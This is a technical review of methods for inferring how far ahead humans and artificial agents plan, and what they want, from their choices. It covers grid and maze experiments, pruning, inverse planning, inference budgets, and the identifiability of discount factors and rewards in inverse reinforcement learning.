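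In the experiment, a triangular grid of disks scrolled down a touchscreen at one of two speeds. Participants worked their way up through 12 rows, each time touching one of the two disks above the last one they had touched. Bigger disks earned more points, from 1 to 81, and participants lost either 1 point or 50 for missing a disk. The researchers compared people with simulated players whose two parameters were the number of rows over which they add up rewards and the number of steps they take before recalculating.

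A computer designed the grids by starting with random disk sizes and changing them one at a time, favoring changes that sent players with different parameters along different paths. After 15,000 steps, the paths overlapped about half as much as they had at the start. Complete separation is impossible because players with different depths will share some moves.

Even with these grids, a single choice rarely showed how far ahead a participant had looked. Each participant faced 400 grids in the main session, or up to 4,400 choices, and only 326 to 382 of those choices, about one in twelve, matched exactly one depth.

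The estimates also depended on the method. When Snider and colleagues matched people's total scores to those of simulated players who recalculated at every step, they got a depth of four rows at the slow speed and two at the fast speed. When they used only the choices that matched a single depth, the averages were 3.3 and 2.8 rows. Estimated depth fell under time pressure with both methods, but by two rows with the first and half a row with the second. Response times gave the estimates some independent support, because people sped up near the end of a grid, starting at about the row where their estimated depth would have reached the last disks.

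Total score is a risky guide to depth because looking further doesn't always earn more. In simulations on these grids, a player who looked five rows ahead whenever possible earned 90 percent of the available points. A player who looked only one to three rows ahead for the first five choices, and further after that, earned 93 percent. Snider and colleagues did test their score method on simulated players, and it recovered the players' average depth to about a tenth of a row. A larger worry is that the study had only six participants, two of whom were also authors.

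### Losses that cut a search short

Snider and colleagues found that people seemed to consider every path within their range, including those that ran through small disks. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) got a different result when good outcomes lay behind large losses. Their 46 participants learned a map of six states, each with two exits that gained or lost a fixed number of points. On each trial, participants started in a random state and tried to earn as many points as possible in two to eight moves. One exit gained 140 points, while others carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group.

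A model that always searched to the end of the tree predicted 77 percent of choices. Predictions improved when the model could stop searching at any step with some probability, and improved again when that probability could differ right after a large loss. The fitted probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere in 40 of the 46 people, so people tended to prune whatever lay beyond one.

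Someone who strongly dislikes losses could make the same choices as someone who prunes, meaning someone who stops looking ahead at a large loss. Suppose a loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 140. A person who stops at the loss values the sequence at −100, and so does a person who sees both outcomes but feels the loss as −240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models with both mechanisms. They found that people weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but pruning was still needed to explain the choices.

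In the 140-point group, pruning didn't lose people any points, because an equally good route always avoided the large losses. In the other two groups it did, but people pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a deliberate way to save effort.

The same experiment contains a good example of a control position. One move lost 20 points but led to the state from which people could earn the 140-point reward. People made this move about 90 percent of the time when they had at least two moves left, enough to collect the reward. With only one move left, they could not reach the reward and the other move earned 20 points, but they took the 20-point loss about 40 percent of the time. Some of the apparent foresight was therefore attraction to a state that had usually led to something good. The final model included this attraction and predicted 91 percent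 of choices.

A follow-up paper, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015), found that people also divide a problem into pieces. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) describes one case in which participants had to plan five moves. The best sequence earned 70 points but began with a large loss, and participants most often chose the second-best sequence, which earned 60. They tended to break the five moves into shorter sequences that ended with the 140-point reward, and to reuse sequences they remembered from earlier trials. A good five-move plan therefore doesn't imply a five-step search, because it may combine two short searches, or one short search and a remembered sequence.

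These findings complicate any test that hides a reward behind a loss. A person may fail it because they stop searching at the loss, even if they look just as far ahead along other branches. Snider and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't prune because they could see the values as disk sizes and didn't have to learn them. If that is right, the way a task displays its rewards can change the search it is meant to measure.

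### When outcomes are random

Randomness makes the search tree bigger. Three steps with two actions each give 8 sequences if outcomes are certain, but 216 if each action can lead to any of three outcomes. Randomness also makes a distant prediction less likely to come true, so the agent gains less from working it out.

Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, tested how people respond to three kinds of randomness, which they call reliability, volatility and controllability. Each participant faced one kind. The researchers measured planning effort by the time people spent on their first choice, which fell as randomness increased for all three kinds. Models fitted to the choices suggest that people planned as if the world were deterministic, rather than calculating expected values. For instance, suppose a move gains 10 points with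 70 percent probability and otherwise loses 10. It is worth only 4 points on average, but someone planning this way might treat it as a sure gain of 10.

In a three-step task from *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants steered a spaceship between planets and could choose a risky action with one likely outcome (90 or 50 percent) and two less likely ones (5 or 25 percent each). They pruned the unlikely branches and planned less deeply. Ignoring everything except the most likely outcome would be an extreme version of this pruning.

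An estimate of depth describes a person in a particular environment. Someone who looks two steps ahead in a noisy task may look five ahead in a predictable one, so a tester who wants to know how far a person *can* look should use a task with predictable outcomes.

### Choosing the most informative positions

Handmade positions like the one with routes A and B separate two or three hypotheses. A model with ten parameters needs a more systematic method, and a standard one is to choose positions by their *mutual information*, which measures how much the choice is expected to reveal about the parameters:

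information = H(choice) − average of H(choice | parameters).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the choice when the correct parameters are unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if they were known.

In the earlier game tree with two moves and two replies, the myopic player chose A about 95 percent of the time and the two-ply player about 12 percent. If the two players are equally probable beforehand, one choice gives about 0.6 of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart with certainty. A choice gives no information about which player is choosing if both choose A 90 percent of the time, or if both choose at random, even though a random choice is as hard to predict as possible.

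Van Opheusden and colleagues used this method for the two-way choices in their four-in-a-row experiments. They selected 84 positions in which the move would reveal as much as possible about the search model's parameters, considering only parameter values that they had already fitted to people. They balanced the set to include 14 trials of each type, such as a choice between two winning moves or between a winning move and a drawing move. Using only human parameter values makes the search for positions efficient, but the same positions might reveal little about a player who chooses moves differently from those people, and the calculation would not show this.

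Nobody selects the positions in real chess games, but an engine can find the informative ones afterwards. The computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Tamal Biswas compare each of a player's moves with a chess engine's evaluations at successive search depths. Suppose the engine rates a capture at +1 up to depth 7 and at −2 from depth 8, while it rates a quiet move at +0.3 at every depth. The capture is a trap, and a player who falls for it has chosen as the engine would at depth 7 or less. One such mistake could have many causes, but thousands of moves can show the depth at which a player's choices usually start to match the engine's.

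The comparison estimates behavioral lookahead in units that depend on the engine. Engines follow some lines beyond their stated depth, drop others early, and evaluate the final positions differently from people. The estimate also doesn't show whether the player searched, since a grandmaster who recognizes the trap from an earlier game would get credit for depth 8 without searching.

### Making people reveal what they look at

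All of these methods infer the search from the choice. *Process tracing* aims to record the search itself, by hiding the information people need for planning and having them uncover it one piece at a time. In one such task, Mouselab-MDP, participants plan a route of three moves through a network of locations, each of which hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants can click on a location to see its value, but each click makes them wait three seconds. They can stop clicking and start moving at any time.

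The web allows only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks. A route alone is therefore very weak evidence of the search behind it, which is a good reason to distrust detailed claims about search algorithms when they are based only on choices.

The clicks support some of those claims. When large gains and losses could be anywhere, 81.5 percent of clicks continued a path that was at least as promising as any other, compared with 51.7 percent for random clicking. This resembles the best-first search in the four-in-a-row model. But people tended to check the start of several paths when large values could occur only there, and to follow one path all the way when large values could occur only at the end.

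When participants could click anywhere and the largest values were at the ends of the paths, they most often looked at an end location first. A forward-search model fitted to their routes would still produce an estimate of search depth, even though they had started at the far end.

Process tracing also has weaknesses. Revealed values stay on the screen, so people don't have to remember them, and a three-second wait may discourage looking ahead that would take almost no effort if done mentally. A click also shows only that someone looked at a value, which may not have affected the route they chose.

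## Can planning limits be inferred when the agent's goals are unknown?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what people were trying to achieve because they had chosen the rules and the points. An outside observer often doesn't know this. If a man walks past one café and eats at another, he may prefer the second café, or he may not have known that the first was open. *Inverse planning* is a method for inferring which goals, beliefs and planning limits would have produced such actions.

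Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out a version with three parts. A *prior* gives the probability of each goal before the agent has acted. A model of a planner turns each goal into probabilities for actions. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers on the right for each goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

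To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rate how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people gave a low rating to a goal that it could have reached sooner through the gap, as the model predicts. A version of the model in which the dot could change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. These correlations don't show whether people's interpretations were right.

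An observer that considers too few goals can underestimate how reliably an agent plans. The fixed-goal version could explain a detour only as randomness, so it matched people's ratings best with a softmax temperature four times as high as in the changing-goal version.

### Adding depth to the unknowns

The planner in these models plans all the way to its goal and errs only at random, but Bayes' rule can also be used to infer an unknown planning depth. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, a depth-1 agent plays the far-sighted move with probability 0.2 and a depth-2 agent plays it with probability 0.8. An observer who starts with even odds sees three far-sighted moves. Their likelihood is 0.2³ = 0.008 for depth 1 and 0.8³ = 0.512 for depth 2. The odds are now 64 to 1 in favor of depth 2, a probability of about 98 percent.

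This calculation assumes that both agents want the same thing. Suppose the tempting move wins a coin now and loses something bigger on the next turn. A depth-1 agent that dislikes coins might also decline it 80 percent of the time. If the observer gives this agent a prior probability of 10 percent and divides the rest equally between the original two, the same three moves give the depth-2 agent a probability of 81 percent. More moves in the same kind of position cannot raise this above 82 percent, because the depth-2 agent and the coin-averse agent are equally likely to decline the coin there. To distinguish them, the observer needs a control position in which taking the coin has no bad consequence. The depth-2 agent should then take the coin, while the coin-averse agent should still decline it.

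Inferring both an agent's goals and its search depth requires more varied evidence than inferring only its depth. It also requires some assumptions about how the agent plans, because behavior alone cannot separate goals from planning.

### Why softmax noise is a poor substitute for limited search

Researchers who infer an agent's goals have usually allowed for its mistakes by applying a softmax choice rule to the values that a perfect planner would calculate for the actions. Many methods of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior, do the same. The practice is still common. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, applies softmax to the estimated cost of the best plan after each action.

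Under such a rule, mistakes depend on how much worse the wrong option is, not on how hard the right one was to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one in a maze where both are easy to find. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star takes no more steps than before but is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star.

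Suppose, for illustration, that the orange star is worth 10 and the blue star 8 in both mazes, after travel costs. An agent following the softmax rule with a temperature of 1 would go to the orange star 88 percent of the time in either maze. An agent with limited search might go there 95 percent of the time in the easy maze and 5 percent in the hard one. If the observer sees the mazes equally often, the best-fitting softmax rule predicts 50 percent in both, so the observer would wrongly infer that the agent doesn't care which star it gets. Giving each maze its own temperature doesn't solve the problem, because a softmax agent chooses the better of two options at least half the time at any temperature.

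Many search models also use a softmax rule to choose the final action, but they apply it to values from a limited search. Those values become less accurate as the search gets harder, so the model can make the same mistake as the agent.

### Treating the search budget as an unknown

Jacob and colleagues replace noise with an *inference budget*, the amount of computation an agent spends before acting. Nobody observes the budget, so the model considers every possible one. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

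P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, b, R),

where b is the budget, R stands for the agent's rewards, and the sum runs over all budgets up to some maximum. Suppose budgets of 1 and 2 lead to the far-sighted move with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, as above, and an agent uses the larger budget on 70 percent of its turns. It then plays the move with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The model draws a new budget for each action, so an agent can think longer on some turns than on others.

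To fit the model, researchers find the rewards and budget probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. They can fit one set of rewards to a whole population and a separate distribution of budgets to each person or group.

Computing the sum would normally mean running the planner separately for every budget. Budgets of 1 to 20 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps per position. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A single 20-step run includes all the shorter searches, so the researcher only has to record which action the algorithm would have chosen after each step.

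They tested the model on simulated agents in mazes, people describing colors, and people playing chess. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the agent's next action in the mazes, the color the speaker meant, and the player's next move in chess.

| Test | What the budget counts | What the researchers fitted along with it | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Steps of search | Rewards at the exits | 44 | 20 |
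| Colors, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the partner | Meanings of descriptions | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colors, rounds grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the partner | Meanings of descriptions | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess | Positions added to the search tree | Nothing | 44.2 | 43.6 to 43.8 |

Each maze had five exits with different rewards. The five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, respectively, scored the positions they reached with a heuristic function, and chose by softmax. The model recovered these search budgets almost perfectly without access to the rewards. The alternative model applied softmax to the true values, and the temperatures it estimated for the five agents did not differ significantly.

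The gap between the budget model's 44 percent and the softmax model's 20 percent is harder to interpret. An agent can move in four directions, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The softmax model did worse than that, and models with a fixed depth of 0 or 20 did worse still, at 5 and 16 percent. These models must have been systematically wrong about where the agents were going, so they were easy to beat. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's errors to the rewards it inferred. If so, it recovered the planning limits well despite getting the goals partly wrong, which is encouraging for anyone mainly interested in the limits.

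In the color game, a speaker saw three colors and described one of them so that a partner could pick it out. A literal speaker names the color. A speaker who thinks about the partner might call a purplish color "blue" because another of the three is more purple. The model represented the weakest players as purely literal and stronger players as a mixture of the two, and it detected the extra reasoning only in the hardest rounds. The accuracies give these findings little support, because a model with no such reasoning got 83.3 percent, which is better than the budget model did when it grouped rounds by difficulty.

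Sometimes we also can't tell from a choice how many rounds of reasoning about another person led to it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple negotiation in which an agent that reasons two levels deep makes the same proposal as one that doesn't reason about its opponent at all.

For chess, the researchers trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then used it in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree by repeatedly following promising lines and updating its estimates. The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Accuracy improved by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. With about 12,000 test moves, chance could shift either model's accuracy by about half a percentage point, though testing both on the same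 moves makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

The chess test also doesn't address unknown goals, because the model assumed that every player wanted to win. It doesn't compare limited search with softmax noise either, because the rival model used the same tree search, with a fitted parameter for how closely the search follows the network's suggestions.

The inferred search budget may rise with rating because stronger players judge positions better, rather than because they search more. The model uses the same evaluation function for every player, so it would mostly represent better judgment as more search. The link between budget and thinking time is better evidence, because a longer time limit lets a player search more without changing how well they judge positions. However, the people who choose slower games may differ from those who choose faster ones.

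### Agents that plan partway

An agent that can explore only a limited number of states often can't plan all the way to its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that makes a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. Each time it plans, it draws a random limit on how many states to explore, which averaged 38 in the main tests. It then searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that scores each path by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance still to go. If the search reaches the limit, the agent heads for a promising state it has found. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

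The observer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new observation, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and eventually replaces the poor ones with copies of better ones. The observer extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so the observer doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

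This approach can explain why an agent fails. In one puzzle, an agent collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. The agent uses its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem and then can't reach any gem. The planning model infers that the agent wanted the blue gem but didn't look far enough ahead. A model with softmax noise favors the red gem as the goal, even after the agent has walked past the red gem's door.

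Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to make the same kinds of judgments about ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model.

The planning model identified the true goal more accurately than a softmax model early in the path, but not later. In a larger set of key-and-door puzzles, it ranked the true goal first 74 percent of the time after seeing a quarter of the path, against 44 percent for a softmax model that the researchers had given the paths in advance. After three quarters of the path, the softmax model was slightly ahead, with 80 percent to 74. The planning model did not need the paths in advance and often used much less computation.

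The researchers were trying to infer goals, so they fixed the average search budget in advance instead of estimating it. The observer chose from a list of 3 to 20 goals, depending on the task. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends the approach to open-ended goals while keeping a limited search budget. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots, representing a goal as a short computer program and inferring it from a few demonstrations.

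### Agents with biases and false beliefs

Limited search is only one reason a planner may act suboptimally. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, also consider agents that have false beliefs or change their preferences as a reward gets closer. The preference changes come from *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now is worth 100 to the agent, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, while $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23. The agent therefore prefers to wait for the $110 when both payments are far off, but takes the $100 once it is available.

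Evans and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they foresee this change. A naive agent heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A naive agent can therefore look many steps ahead and still fail to carry out its plan, because it mispredicts its own future choices.

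Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. In one example, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and once takes a longer route to eat at the vegetarian café. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. If the model assumes that preferences stay the same over time, the inferred preference is for donuts. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 percent said the agent preferred the café.

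Both figures are close to 50 percent, and there was no real agent whose preferences could settle the question. The more useful result may be that many explanations fit the same path. For example, an agent that took the long route past a closed noodle shop may have thought the shop was open. In another experiment, people who wrote their own explanations of the trips suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

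Limited attention is another possible cause. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers that plan well but leave some objects out of their plans. One driver tends to ignore ice. The researchers tried to reproduce its behavior with a second driver that notices everything, adjusting the second driver's randomness and discount rate and adding a reward for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best imitation mostly used the first patch and sometimes didn't reach its destination. The fit still produced a discount rate, but that rate didn't explain why the original driver had crossed the ice.

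Banerjee and colleagues recovered the attention biases from behavior when they fitted the right kind of model. In simulations based on real traffic scenes, they needed at least 12 minutes of driving per agent. But they assumed the driver's rewards were known and haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

### Would the maze result hold for an unknown agent?

All these methods get information about the hidden quantities by assuming something else about the planner.

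| Method | What it infers | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Goals | Plans all the way to the goal, with softmax noise |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Rewards and search budget | A known search algorithm and a known form of heuristic function |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Search budget | Wants to win, uses Monte Carlo tree search and evaluates positions as the trained network does |
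| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Goals and partial plans | Noisy A* search, a known heuristic function and a typical budget set in advance |
| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, beliefs and discounting | Plans to the end, with particular kinds of bias |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Attention biases | Known rewards and a fixed list of possible biases |

In the maze test, Jacob and colleagues generated the paths with the same kind of model that they later fitted, so the model's assumptions were true of the data. This model recovery test showed that paths can contain enough information to estimate a search budget when the rewards are unknown, and that a softmax temperature doesn't capture that information. They did not test what budget the method would estimate for an agent that plans in some other way.

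That budget could be badly wrong. The maze model's heuristic function measures the distance to each exit, ignoring walls. An agent that had memorized the corridors could look one step ahead, pick the square with the shortest real route, and reach the exit efficiently. The fitted model could only explain this efficiency as the result of a long search, so the estimated budget would probably be large.

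A better test would generate paths from planners that the fitted model doesn't include, and check whether the model still gives larger estimates for agents that search further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a similar test for goals. When the simulated agents used a cruder heuristic function than the observer assumed, the observer's accuracy in a block-stacking task fell from 87 to 43 percent, partly because the agents' behavior had become more random. When agents in the key-and-door puzzles used a better heuristic function than the observer assumed, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent. On paths from five people, accuracy was 79 percent in the key-and-door puzzles and 73 percent in block stacking. Goal inference can therefore stay accurate when the model of the planner is moderately wrong. But an observer can often infer an agent's goal without knowing how it chose its route, whereas an estimate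 of its budget depends on how it made that choice.

More recent work on estimating the horizon has the same limitation. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for versions of the Mouselab clicking task that best reveal whether an agent plans one, two or three steps ahead. With five runs per simulated agent, the most probable horizon was correct a third of the time in the shallowest tree, which is no better than guessing, and about 70 percent of the time in trees of five or six levels. The choice of task clearly matters, but they also generated the data from the planner they fitted and assumed known rewards.

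An AI agent may violate another common assumption, that it makes choices the same way throughout the observation period. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent that is still improving. It proves that the observer can reliably infer the agent's rewards in some cases and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

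Researchers can also assume much less about how the agent plans and accept a less specific answer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on some internal model of the world, and derive bounds on what it might do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds limit how confidently anyone can predict the agent from past behavior alone, but they don't give its search depth.

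## Can a short horizon be told apart from different goals?

An agent that turns down a later reward may discount the future steeply, or it may not value that reward much. Suppose it can take 1 unit of reward now, or wait n steps for something it values at R units. If its discount factor is γ, it waits when Rγⁿ is more than 1. An observer sees that it waits when n is 3 but not when n is 4.

A patient agent with γ = 0.9 and R = 1.4 does this, because 1.4 × 0.9³ is 1.02 and 1.4 × 0.9⁴ is 0.92. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and R = 9 does too, because the two values are then 1.13 and 0.56. Every γ between 0 and 1 has some range of R that fits. An observer who knows that R is 1.4 can infer that γ lies between about 0.89 and 0.92, and one who knows that γ is 0.5 can infer that R lies between 8 and 16.

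Doubling the later reward distinguishes the two agents, because the patient one now waits up to 9 steps and the impatient one up to 4. The longest wait is about log R / log(1/γ), so doubling R adds log 2 / log(1/γ) steps, which is 6.6 for the patient agent and 1 for the impatient one. The increase depends on γ but not on R, so the observer can estimate γ without knowing how much the agent valued the original reward.

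The observer needs to know that doubling the payoff doubles its value to the agent. An agent with γ = 0.95 that values a payoff in proportion to its square root makes almost the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.9 that values a payoff in proportion to its size. The observer can avoid this problem by varying the probability of a fixed prize instead of its size. To an agent that maximizes expected value, an 80 percent chance of a prize is worth twice as much as a 40 percent chance, however much it values the prize.

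### Discounting or a hard cutoff

An agent with a hard cutoff at 3 steps counts rewards within 3 steps in full and ignores later ones, so it also waits 3 steps but not 4 for any R above 1. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, which divides a reward's value by 1 plus the delay, does the same when R = 4.3. The table gives the longest wait each agent accepts as the later reward grows.

| Agent | Original reward | Doubled | Times 4 | Times 8 |
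|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9, R = 1.4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5, R = 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, R = 4.3 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 33 |
| Hard cutoff at 3 steps, R = 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each time the delayed payoff doubles, an exponential discounter will wait about the same number of extra steps, while a hyperbolic discounter will wait roughly twice as long. A large enough payoff will get any agent that discounts to wait, because the weight it gives the payoff (γⁿ after n steps, in the exponential case) never reaches zero. But the size of the payoff makes no difference to an agent whose planning horizon ends before the payoff arrives.

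A real test can only approximate this, because nobody can offer unlimited rewards. An agent that gives step 4 a weight of 0.0001 looks like one with a cutoff until the later reward is worth 10,000 times the immediate one. There may also be a limit to how much the agent values any reward. If nothing is worth more than 20 units to the impatient agent, it will never give up 1 unit now for a reward more than 4 steps away. The tester can get around this limit by shrinking the immediate reward. If only 0.01 units are available now, the impatient agent will wait up to 10 steps for a reward worth 20, while the agent with a cutoff will take the 0.01 once the larger reward is more than 3 steps away.

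A modest later reward can also distinguish the two agents. If it is worth 1.05, the agent with a cutoff still waits 3 steps for it, but the agent with γ = 0.9 won't wait even one.

Another test adds the same delay to both options. The agent chooses in advance between 1 unit at step 3 and 1.4 units at step 6, then chooses again at step 3. The patient exponential discounter prefers the 1.4 both times. At first, the agent with a cutoff sees only the earlier reward and picks it, but at step 3 it prefers to wait. Hyperbolic discounters switch the other way, from waiting to taking the early reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites an older proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

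These tests measure how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, not its search depth.

### Any behavior fits a one-step planner

All of this assumes that the agent cares about how much reward it gets and when. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer without such assumptions. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and tries to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

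"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. A second construction matters more for estimating horizons. It gives the agent 1 point for doing whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, then reproduces the policy exactly. For example, an agent that gets a point for each move a certain grandmaster would make plays just like the grandmaster while looking only one step ahead.

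This result also applies to the doubling test, because a one-step agent could get a point for waiting up to 3 steps for the original reward and up to 9 for the doubled one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule this one out, even though it seems absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that fit the behavior also determine the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The greedy pair needs only a description of the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is close to as simple as possible. A planner that always does the worst thing for the opposite reward is also about as simple as the sensible explanation.

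They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation of a human's behavior is much more complicated than these trivial ones because it has to specify many particular biases. This is a conjecture, and it may not hold for an artificial agent with a short search routine and a simple goal. Even then, the true explanation would be barely simpler than the greedy pair, which can use the same short program to describe the policy.

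Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which can't be derived from the observations. A tester would naturally assume that an agent values outcomes rather than particular moves. This assumption rules out the one-step agent that gets a point for each correct move, but observing more choices could not establish that the assumption is true.

### Recovering the reward when the horizon is known

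*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that apply a softmax choice rule to the long-run value of each action. It assumes that only the reward is unknown. The observer knows the discount factor, the amount of randomness λ in the agent's choices, how actions change the state, and the exact probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s.

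It remains unknown even then. Pick any number v(s) for each state to serve as its long-run value. The reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behavior. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and the 10 values of v are left free. An agent may take an action because it likes the action or because it likes where the action leads, and one policy can't separate the two.

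If v is zero in every state, the term containing γ in the formula vanishes and the reward is λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward behaves the same way whatever its discount factor, so its behavior gives no evidence about its horizon. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods similarly tacitly assume a myopic agent, because they treat long-run value as the same in every state.

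Observing a second policy can resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward determine that reward up to an added constant if the agents have different known discount factors or act in environments with different dynamics. One agent observed in two such environments is enough if its reward stays the same. The pair must also meet a technical condition, roughly that actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. For example, if every action led to the same next state, a second discount factor wouldn't help.

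Barely meeting the condition doesn't help much in practice. The observer has to solve a set of linear equations, and if the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. More importantly, the theorem assumes the discount factors are known, so it shows how to recover the agent's goals given its horizon but doesn't show how to estimate the horizon from behavior.

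Even an observer who knows an agent's horizon and has unlimited data on its behavior in one environment generally can't predict what it would do with a longer horizon. Skalse and Abate study softmax agents with any form of discounting, including hard cutoffs, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. They show that many rewards fit such an agent's behavior equally well but imply different behavior under another discount function. This is true in nearly every environment if the two discount functions give different weights to the next step relative to the present one. If they first differ at a later step, it is still true in some environments.

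With non-exponential discounting, the observer also has to know how the agent deals with its own changes of mind. In Skalse and Abate's example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for 1 point, then exercise for −16 points, and then receive a benefit of 30 points. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home. Of the two types described earlier, the naive agent buys the membership and doesn't use it, and the sophisticated agent doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which buys it and exercises because it sticks to its original plan. All three have the same reward and discount function, and they would have acted alike if their discounting were exponential.

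### Several agents with one goal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the observer knows the discount factors. It considers several expert agents that share one reward but discount it differently. Its example is intensive care, where some physicians take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

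More agents help because each adds more equations than unknowns. In a problem with 5 states and 3 actions, another softmax agent adds 15 equations, one for each action in each state, but only 6 unknowns, which are 5 values and a discount factor. Yao and colleagues can test any proposed set of discount factors by checking whether the equations have a solution, which would mean that some shared reward explains all the agents.

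They did this in three small simulated tasks, trying discount factors at intervals of 0.01. With two agents in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that fitted perfectly. About 40 percent of those rewards did badly when the researchers used them in new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors had a reward that fitted in any of the three tasks.

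This is the most encouraging result for an observer who knows neither the goals nor the horizons, but it comes from three small problems and is not a general theorem. The check also used exact policies. An observer who has to estimate the policies must accept approximate fits, which lets in more wrong answers. Agents that choose without randomness reveal even less. For these agents, another of the researchers' algorithms estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in the simplest task, which put the agents in the right order but didn't match the true values.

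The agents must also share a goal. If one physician removes ventilators early because she worries more about infection, the method will model this difference in goals as a difference in horizon.

### The same problem in economics

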